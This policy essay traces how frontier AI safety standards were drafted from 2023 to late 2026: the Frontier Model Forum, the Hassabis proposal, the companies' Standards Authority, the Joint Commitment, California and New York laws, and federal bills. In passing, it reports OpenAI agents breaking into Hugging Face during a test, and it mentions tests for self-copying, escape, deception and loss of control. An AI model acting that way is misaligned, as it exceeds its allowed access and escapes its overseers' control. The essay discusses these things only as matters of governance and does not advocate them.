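Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they accepted the White House commitments. They wanted it to promote safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support uses of AI in areas such as medicine and climate change. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists narrower aims: to advance the science of frontier safety, to help companies, governments and researchers share information, and to "identify best practices and support standards development", which leaves the writing of standards to someone else.

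Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. Members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The board listed in the annual report has one person from each of the six member companies and no independent members. At least four of the six board members work in policy or external affairs. Several leading developers had no seat, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

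The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that had revenue of $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, $3 million pays for at most 12 people, with nothing left for rent or computing power. It would also not cover the participants' time in one 400-person trial testing whether AI helps people with biological weapons. The Forum's members could easily afford to give it more.

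A separate AI Safety Fund has about $12 million from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

Some of that money has paid for tests that a standard could specify. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many based on original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but was withholding them until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous.

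The Forum's own writing consists mainly of short issue briefs and longer technical reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. These are the ones closest to safety standards:

| Date | Title | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | What is Red Teaming? | Brief |
| July 2024 | Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Brief |
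| July 2024 | Foundational Security Practices | Brief |
| November 2024 | Components of Safety Frameworks | Brief |
| February 2025 | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks | Brief |
| April 2025 | Frontier Capability Assessments | Technical report |
| May 2025 | Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds | Brief |
| June 2025 | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |
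| June 2025 | Frontier Mitigations | Technical report |
| August 2025 | Third-Party Assessments | Technical report |
| February 2026 | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |
| May 2026 | Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks | Brief |

The Forum published its first technical report almost 21 months after it began. NIST took nine months to write its generative AI profile, and the EU's experts took about as long to write their code. The companies, which had no deadline and only a very small staff, were slower. Most people in 2023 would have expected them to be the fastest, since they had the knowledge and needed nobody's permission.

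### Requirements or descriptions?

ISO, a formal standards body, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations in its standards, so an auditor knows which provisions are compulsory.

The technical report on frontier capability assessments covers the dangerous capability evaluations that the 2023 proposals depended on. The Frontier Model Forum describes the report as a discussion of "emerging industry practices" and "a snapshot of current practices", because the science is moving quickly. Since the report only describes practices, even the Forum's own members don't have to follow it.

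Suppose one Forum member tests whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons by giving it only a multiple-choice exam, while the other five members also run trials with people. An auditor could use the Forum's work to show that this company does less than its peers, but not that it had broken a rule.

The Frontier Model Forum was right not to set a minimum safety score for models. Eight of its 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title, which suggests that the methods are still unsettled. But it could still have written a standard for the safety procedures its members follow.

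The May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds went further. According to the Forum's annual report, it highlights an emerging consensus among companies on the point at which a model's biological abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". It is useful for rival companies to roughly agree on where the danger starts, and NIST's draft guidelines on misuse contain nothing like it. But "may" leaves the decision to each company, and "and/or" lets a company respond with more tests instead of more safeguards.

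The Forum's descriptions could still acquire some legal force, because courts in negligence cases and the EU's code both take account of industry practice. A developer that did less than the Forum describes could have trouble in court or under the code. This gives the Forum's members a reason to describe only what all of them already do.

### The case for an industry body, and its limits

The main argument for letting companies write the standards is that they know their models best. Their staff see the models fail months before anyone else does, and outside testers have repeatedly needed their help. Companies are also the first to learn when a safeguard is impractical or a new training method makes an old test useless.

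An industry body can also handle secrets that would be hard to share with dozens of national delegations. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as new ways around their safeguards), threats (such as groups trying to steal a model), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The same month, the Forum proposed three tiers for reporting the results of biological tests, with some results open to the public, some limited to trusted experts, and some kept inside the company. A standard on biological weapons would need a similar arrangement.

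Enforcement is the obvious weakness. The Forum can't fine anyone or stop a release. At most, it could plausibly expel a member that ignored its advice, and that company could keep selling its models.

The need for agreement among members is a less obvious problem, but it may weaken the standards more. Suppose the six companies were asked how long outside testers should have with a model before release, and answered 30, 25, 20, 20, 10 and 5 working days (the figures are invented). If the Forum published only what everyone accepted, the standard would be five days. A majority vote would produce a higher number, but the outvoted companies, which would be the ones that most needed the rule, could leave.

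Competition law also limits the companies' ability to write the standards themselves. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept private safety standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they have punished abuses. In the 1970s, an executive of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and helped arrange an official-looking letter implying that a smaller rival's device was unsafe. The company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable.

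A shared test method carries little antitrust risk. An agreement among the leading developers to delay releases or slow development carries more, because competition law is especially strict about rivals agreeing to supply less. A 2004 law gives standards organisations some protection, including from triple damages, if they notify the government of their work. But it covers only organisations with open and balanced procedures, much like those in OMB's definition of a consensus body, and it does not protect the companies that take part. A members-only club of developers would probably not qualify.

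Government supervision can help with this problem. Courts have sometimes exempted the securities industry's self-regulators from competition law because the SEC supervises their rules. But in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to exempt an exchange that had told its members to cut off an outside dealer without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. An AI body that answered to a federal agency would be in a better legal position than one that answered only to its members.

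### A FINRA for AI

In 2026, the lack of agreed standards caused problems for the companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes how the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure for either side to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. A company in that position might well prefer strict written rules to unpredictable decisions by officials.

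On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and proposed a national standards body for frontier AI. It would resemble FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, and answer to the US government. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other laboratories and European officials.

The body would write the tests, including the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier", and update them as models improved. It would test those models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception, working with government laboratories on national security. The rules would apply to every frontier model, wherever it was made and whether or not anyone could download it. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

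The companies would provide most of the money, because Hassabis thought the body would need enough to hire first-rate specialists and rent computing power for large-scale testing. Independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), would hold a majority on the board, and the other seats would go to people from industry, government and the open-source community. On paper this is a large improvement on the Forum's board, which consists entirely of employees of its member companies.

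Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Axios describes the review period as up to 30 days before release, while Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes it as at least 30 days. Either could be enough for automated tests and some red-teaming. But RAND gave its teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack, so a trial like that would have to start earlier or finish after the model was released.

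Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", making them compulsory "could quickly follow", and a model that failed could not be deployed in the United States. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. But like the 2023 white paper, the proposal leaves unclear who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but told reporters that there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

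The proposal attracted unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a government agency with the power to block unsafe models. Critics pointed to conflicts of interest and to complaints that FINRA has been too lenient with large brokers.

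The administration had a similar plan. Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC would supervise the new body, as it supervises FINRA. The SEC has decades of experience overseeing self-regulators, but its authority covers the securities industry, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an AI body under the SEC could keep a model off the market.

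### What two former officials would change

The plan soon drew a detailed response from former NSA chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen, former NIST chief AI adviser Elham Tabassi, and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. They thought that a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but that its success would depend on how it dealt with five problems.

Money came first. Companies that pay for their own evaluation resemble the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the financial crisis of 2008. An independent majority on the board helps only partly, because supposedly independent members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work into three parts:

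- Neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence them.
- The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks.
- Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. For example, RAND could contribute its experience with classified research and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

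This deals with the conflict of interest better than any arrangement of board seats, but neutral money is hard to find. The government could provide it, but the centre at NIST has a budget of only $10 million. Philanthropy could too, but much of the philanthropic money in this field comes from people who made it in technology. A strict reading of the rule would exclude donors such as Jaan Tallinn, who gave to the AI Safety Fund and was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

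The second problem is secrecy. An organisation with early access to every leading laboratory's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to settle in advance what it would publish, what it would tell only the developer, and what it would classify. A small group with security clearance would help improve the tests by passing on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

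Companies currently grant access to their models one release at a time and can refuse it. The proposed remedy is to put several years of funding and access into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models used only inside the company. This would fill a serious gap in the Hassabis plan, because a review shortly before release does nothing about accidents during development, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

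The other two problems are legitimacy and measurement. Foreign governments may distrust an American body funded by American companies, so Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups. They also see no settled science of assessing frontier models, so they would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's passing a particular benchmark. They would state openly that early evaluations were provisional. Their approach would therefore start with a process standard, whereas Hassabis wanted a test that models could fail.

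### A standards authority without a supervisor

The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but the order stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

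The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three laboratories had begun discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to slow down and to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to launch an AI safety body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Reports of the plan rely on unnamed sources, and many details were undecided.

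According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. These are sensible choices. The 2023 commitments were too vague to audit, and the authority could specify how many days count as "sufficient time", which neither the Forum nor NIST has done. Certified auditors would also be useful to any future regulator.

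The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. NIST's centre already does some of that work, but some members doubted that the centre had the resources to do all of it. The group was also considering possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano were among the possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached all the candidates.

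The authority would decide which models count as frontier models, and so which companies it evaluates. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though they could be included later if their models became capable enough. Hassabis had wanted the rules to cover every frontier model, open or closed. An authority without legal power can only cover companies that agree to take part. This makes it easier to start with three willing laboratories, but it leaves out the least willing developers.

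Some competitors saw the plan as an attempt to control the market. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but his objection is about "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

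Cohere competes with the three companies and would benefit if customers distrusted them, but its objection has merit. A standard that requires months of work by scarce specialists costs a large laboratory very little as a share of its revenue, but it could keep a smaller one out of the market. If big customers or insurers began to ask for the authority's certificate, a developer would need one even if no law required it.

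The plan partly meets this objection. Developers below the frontier threshold would not have to be tested, and Hassabis's version included board seats for independent experts and the open-source community. But a company left out of the first round may have no say while the founders choose the threshold and the tests, which could later apply to it. Publishing the drafts and letting any developer comment and vote would answer Gomez better and help under competition law, but it would also bring back some of the delays that slowed the formal standards bodies.

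Dropping federal oversight let the three companies move faster and avoid the constitutional limits on private regulators. It also left them unable to bind companies that refuse to join, and without the legal protection that an agency's supervision can bring. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by setting up a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem.

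### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, five days after the plan became public, Trump met technology executives and released a much simpler one-page document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the signatories as Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not listed.

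Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
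3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts. It covers training as well as release, so it could in principle have caught that summer's accidents. The independent board committee is also an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which did not include one.

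The outside auditor has to judge only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer's control for biological weapons is a single exam with no human participants. If the developer ran the exam properly and reported the score to its board committee, the auditor could give it a clean report, even if the exam revealed very little. Financial auditors have less of this problem because accounting standards specify what the accounts must contain, and a board under the SEC's supervision writes the standards for the audit. The Joint Commitment creates demand for AI auditors but doesn't give them similar standards to apply.

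None of the four layers specifies a test result that would stop a release, or requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or show them to the government. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the commitments as voluntary safety standards, but they are so general that two auditors might reach different verdicts. That generality is probably why so many companies could sign. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, although they had opposed the draft order about two months earlier.

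The White House announced no way of enforcing the deal. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning, and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can act against companies for deceiving the public, so it would be the obvious agency to pursue a signatory that falsely claimed to have these controls.

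Zuckerberg told reporters that the document was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, also saw it as a path towards self-regulation and called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

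In early October, Trump chose four officials to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot make the commitment binding either.

The companies have continued to sign general pledges. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that had accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. The negotiations took about two months. The three laboratories do not appear to have announced the launch of their Standards Authority by 4 December, though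 their target date had not yet passed.

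## Could a regulator or legislature write the standards directly?

The Standards Authority and the Joint Commitment cover only companies that agree to them. A legislature can bind companies without their agreement, either by putting safety requirements into a statute or by ordering an agency to write them as regulations. American politicians have proposed both since 2023, but the state laws that have passed mostly let each developer write its own safety rules.

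### The licensing proposals of 2023

At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Sam Altman what rules he would make. Altman wanted a licensing agency, safety standards built around dangerous capability evaluations, and independent audits. He had performance standards in mind, since he spoke of specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape.

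Altman did not tell Kennedy who would write the tests, but in his written testimony he recommended that the government help a broad range of experts and organisations develop the standards and keep them up to date. The new agency would therefore have enforced standards written mostly by others. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer such rules, Altman offered to send recommendations, which suggests how heavily the Senate would have depended on the companies for expertise.

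Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. In September 2023 they published a one-page framework for legislation, under which an independent oversight body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not specify what a test should measure or which results should make a developer lose its licence. The oversight body would presumably have had to decide, but the senators described its powers to license and audit without mentioning a power to write standards.

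Neither proposal became law. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in late 2024 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

### How an agency writes a rule

To make a binding rule, a US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. It uses the same procedure, called "notice and comment", to adopt an outside standard. The White House reviews important rules before the agency proposes them and again before it issues them, and each review can take 90 days. Companies can then sue, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored serious objections. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a vague instruction from Congress to "keep AI safe" would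 give a regulator rather weak support in court.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 16 rules it studied had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. By these figures, an agency would be no faster than ISO, and possibly slower.

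In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A test proposed at the start of such a period would probably be useless by the end. The agency could not replace it with a very different test at the last minute, because people must have had a fair chance to comment on whatever it adopts.

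Agencies can partly avoid this problem by putting a broad duty in the regulation and the technical detail in guidance, which they can change much faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, publishes guides describing methods that its staff accept, and a reactor operator may use another method if it can justify it. An AI regulator could require a developer to use an accepted method to measure how much its model could help someone make biological weapons, then revise its list of accepted methods every few months. The list would not be binding by itself, but few companies would want to defend a different test shortly before a launch.

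Someone at the agency would still have to know which methods belong on the list. A statute could require developers to hand over unreleased models, but the agency would have as much trouble hiring as NIST does. Congress could allow higher salaries, as it does for the SEC, but many of the people the agency would need have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Such rules make sense, but they would exclude some of the few people able to write the tests.

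Congress has sometimes set numerical standards itself instead of leaving them to an agency. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut certain emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years, although no car on sale could meet the limit. The companies got extensions, but they also adopted the catalytic converter. Congress could set this limit because engineers already knew how to measure exhaust emissions. For frontier AI, legislators have been willing to specify numbers for computing power, revenue, deaths and reporting deadlines. They have not set a numerical limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon, and it is hard to see what they could have based one on, given the evidence from 2023 and 2024.

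### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that legislatures and agencies lacked the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that self-regulation did not make companies answer to the public. They proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The private regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

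This approach would suit self-driving cars well. The government could set a maximum rate of serious crashes. One private regulator might then require particular sensors, and another might monitor driving data and step in after near misses. Officials would not need to understand either method in much detail, because they could check the crash rate.

Catastrophic risks are harder to handle this way. An AI-assisted biological attack might never happen, or might happen once, so a government could not tell a good private regulator from a lucky one by its results. It would have to judge the regulator's methods directly, which takes the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without. Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, but that oversight is weakest when the harms are rare.

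### What California and New York assigned to developers

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that did not become law. It would have required each developer of a covered model to write its own safety and security protocol, and prohibited release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model, set binding rules for audits and issued guidance on preventing risk. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from NIST and other reputable standards organisations.

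The state would have written the rules for auditors, and developers would have written the safety rules. Because nobody would have defined "unreasonable" in advance, each developer would have judged for itself what was unreasonable. If the attorney general sued, a court might have disagreed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also noted that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks, though NIST appears never to have finished it.

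Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the prohibition and became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test their models against those thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their model weights. They must follow the framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

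Outside standards enter the law through that framework, in which the developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not name particular standards or specify how much of any standard a developer must adopt. Suppose one company writes that it will follow a NIST protocol for measuring how much a model helps people with biological weapons, using at least 400 participants. If it then uses 40, California can fine it. If a second company writes that it has considered the protocol but prefers a multiple-choice exam, it complies by running the exam as described.

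This is a kind of incorporation by reference in which the developer, rather than an agency, chooses what to incorporate. It avoids the usual delay, because a company can adopt a new edition of a standard on the day it comes out. But a company can also drop a standard, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company that adopts a demanding standard also takes on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer commitments avoid.

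Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, makes the lack of standards one of its main complaints in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It also expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases unless outside verification is compulsory. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under SB 53 and favours a similar federal law, with published frameworks and a flexible minimum set of transparency standards. SB 53 makes a company's safety practices visible but gives the state very little say in whether they are good enough, which is consistent with both positions.

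New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way, but within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to write their own safety protocols but banned them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. New York did add an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

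Illinois has since joined them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most pro-regulatory bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Legislators could pass such laws quickly because the companies had already written most of the content.

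### Amodei's aviation regulator

Anthropic supported the state laws, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aeroplanes. Qualified third parties, either an agency or private organisations inspected by the government, would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Amodei calls the private option "regulatory markets", a name his co-founder Clark helped give it.

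The private testers would work "according to certain standards", but the essay does not say who would write them. The comparison with aviation suggests that a regulator might, because the FAA itself writes the airworthiness rules for airliners. For small aeroplanes, however, the FAA has since 2017 set broad safety goals and accepted industry consensus standards as ways of meeting them.

The detailed proposal released with the essay gives the government a smaller part in the drafting. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would have each developer write and follow a safety framework that describes "the standards relied on". An agency would review who is covered and could perhaps write rules to keep guidance current, with safeguards against too much discretion. In one version of the enforcement powers, the agency could act only on listed failures, not on its own assessment of a model's risk.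 These failures include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The evaluator's judgment would then function as a standard. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

A draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim sharply criticizes the bill but credits it with good security provisions. His objection to keeping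 the department from setting standards seems right, because the bill would also override state laws, leaving only Congress able to tighten the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

OpenAI had published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the proposal depends on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that mostly do not exist yet, and leaves much of the work of developing them to policymakers. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal also could not block a release. Altman no longer favored the national licensing agency he had backed in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he now wanted an American-led international forum, similar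 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June, which would also have had large developers write their own frameworks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

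The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits the drafting among three parties. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Each large developer would write a framework that meets those requirements and sets its own risk thresholds. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would use its own tests.

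The third part is close to what Hadfield and Clark proposed. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it intends to use and how it will keep them current. The under secretary may grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and must revoke it if new technology makes the methods obsolete. Officials would therefore approve tests rather than write them. Over time the approved plans could become a standard in practice, much as court decisions become law, but two licensed verifiers could still test for the same danger in quite different ways.

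The bill does set a goal for safeguards, which must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On one natural reading, a model likely to produce more than $10 billion of benefits would be acceptable even if it carried a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. Many people would reject that trade. The bill also gives no method for estimating the benefits or the risk, so verifiers would have a lot of freedom.

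The under secretary would have 180 days to issue the rules on frameworks and verifiers through notice and comment. The quickest rule in the 2009 study took twice as long. The usual 60-day comment period and two full White House reviews would alone take 240 days. The department could publish rules on time if the White House hurried, but they would probably be general.

It is uncertain how strict the minimum requirements could be. The Act sets no upper limit on what the under secretary can require, which might allow a cap on dangerous capabilities. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a weak federal minimum would be hard to correct elsewhere. Trahan proposed revisions in November, but in December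 Hashim, Irwin and Ford still found no binding federal safety standards in the bill.

### Proposals for government-written standards

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 would give the government a larger role in drafting the standards. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for NIST to develop "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" and for no covered model to be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. The standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape their testing environments, with separate standards for open models.

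This was a considerable change for Cantwell, who had co-sponsored a bill earlier in the year that called for only voluntary testing standards from NIST. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide as saying that the means of enforcement would come out in later discussions. NIST would have to set a measurable limit for frontier models, which it has never done, and its AI centre would need a much larger budget to try.

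Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules". The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The government would set the standards, but the announcement does not name the agency that would write them (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). State legislatures, such as California's or New York's, could still set stricter standards than the federal ones.

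*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another November proposal, would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would be modelled on the government's existing classifications for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. This would bring in people who know how weapons programmes work. However, six months is very little time for that many agencies to agree, and they would not have the decades of accident and infection records that a hazard scale for pathogens can rely on.

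| Proposal | Who would write the requirements | Who would decide how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Each developer, perhaps with agency guidance | The developer and an independent evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Each developer, within minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department | The developer and, for the largest, a licensed verifier |
| Cantwell's principles (October) | NIST | NIST |
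| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | The government; no agency named | Not stated |
| Hazard-level framework (November) | NIST with other federal agencies | The same agencies |

Of these, only the FRONTIER Act is a bill before Congress, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has been working on a bill without Cantwell, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. If Congress passed a law in 2027 and the agency took the average four years to write its rules, the first government-written standard would arrive in 2031.

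### Britain

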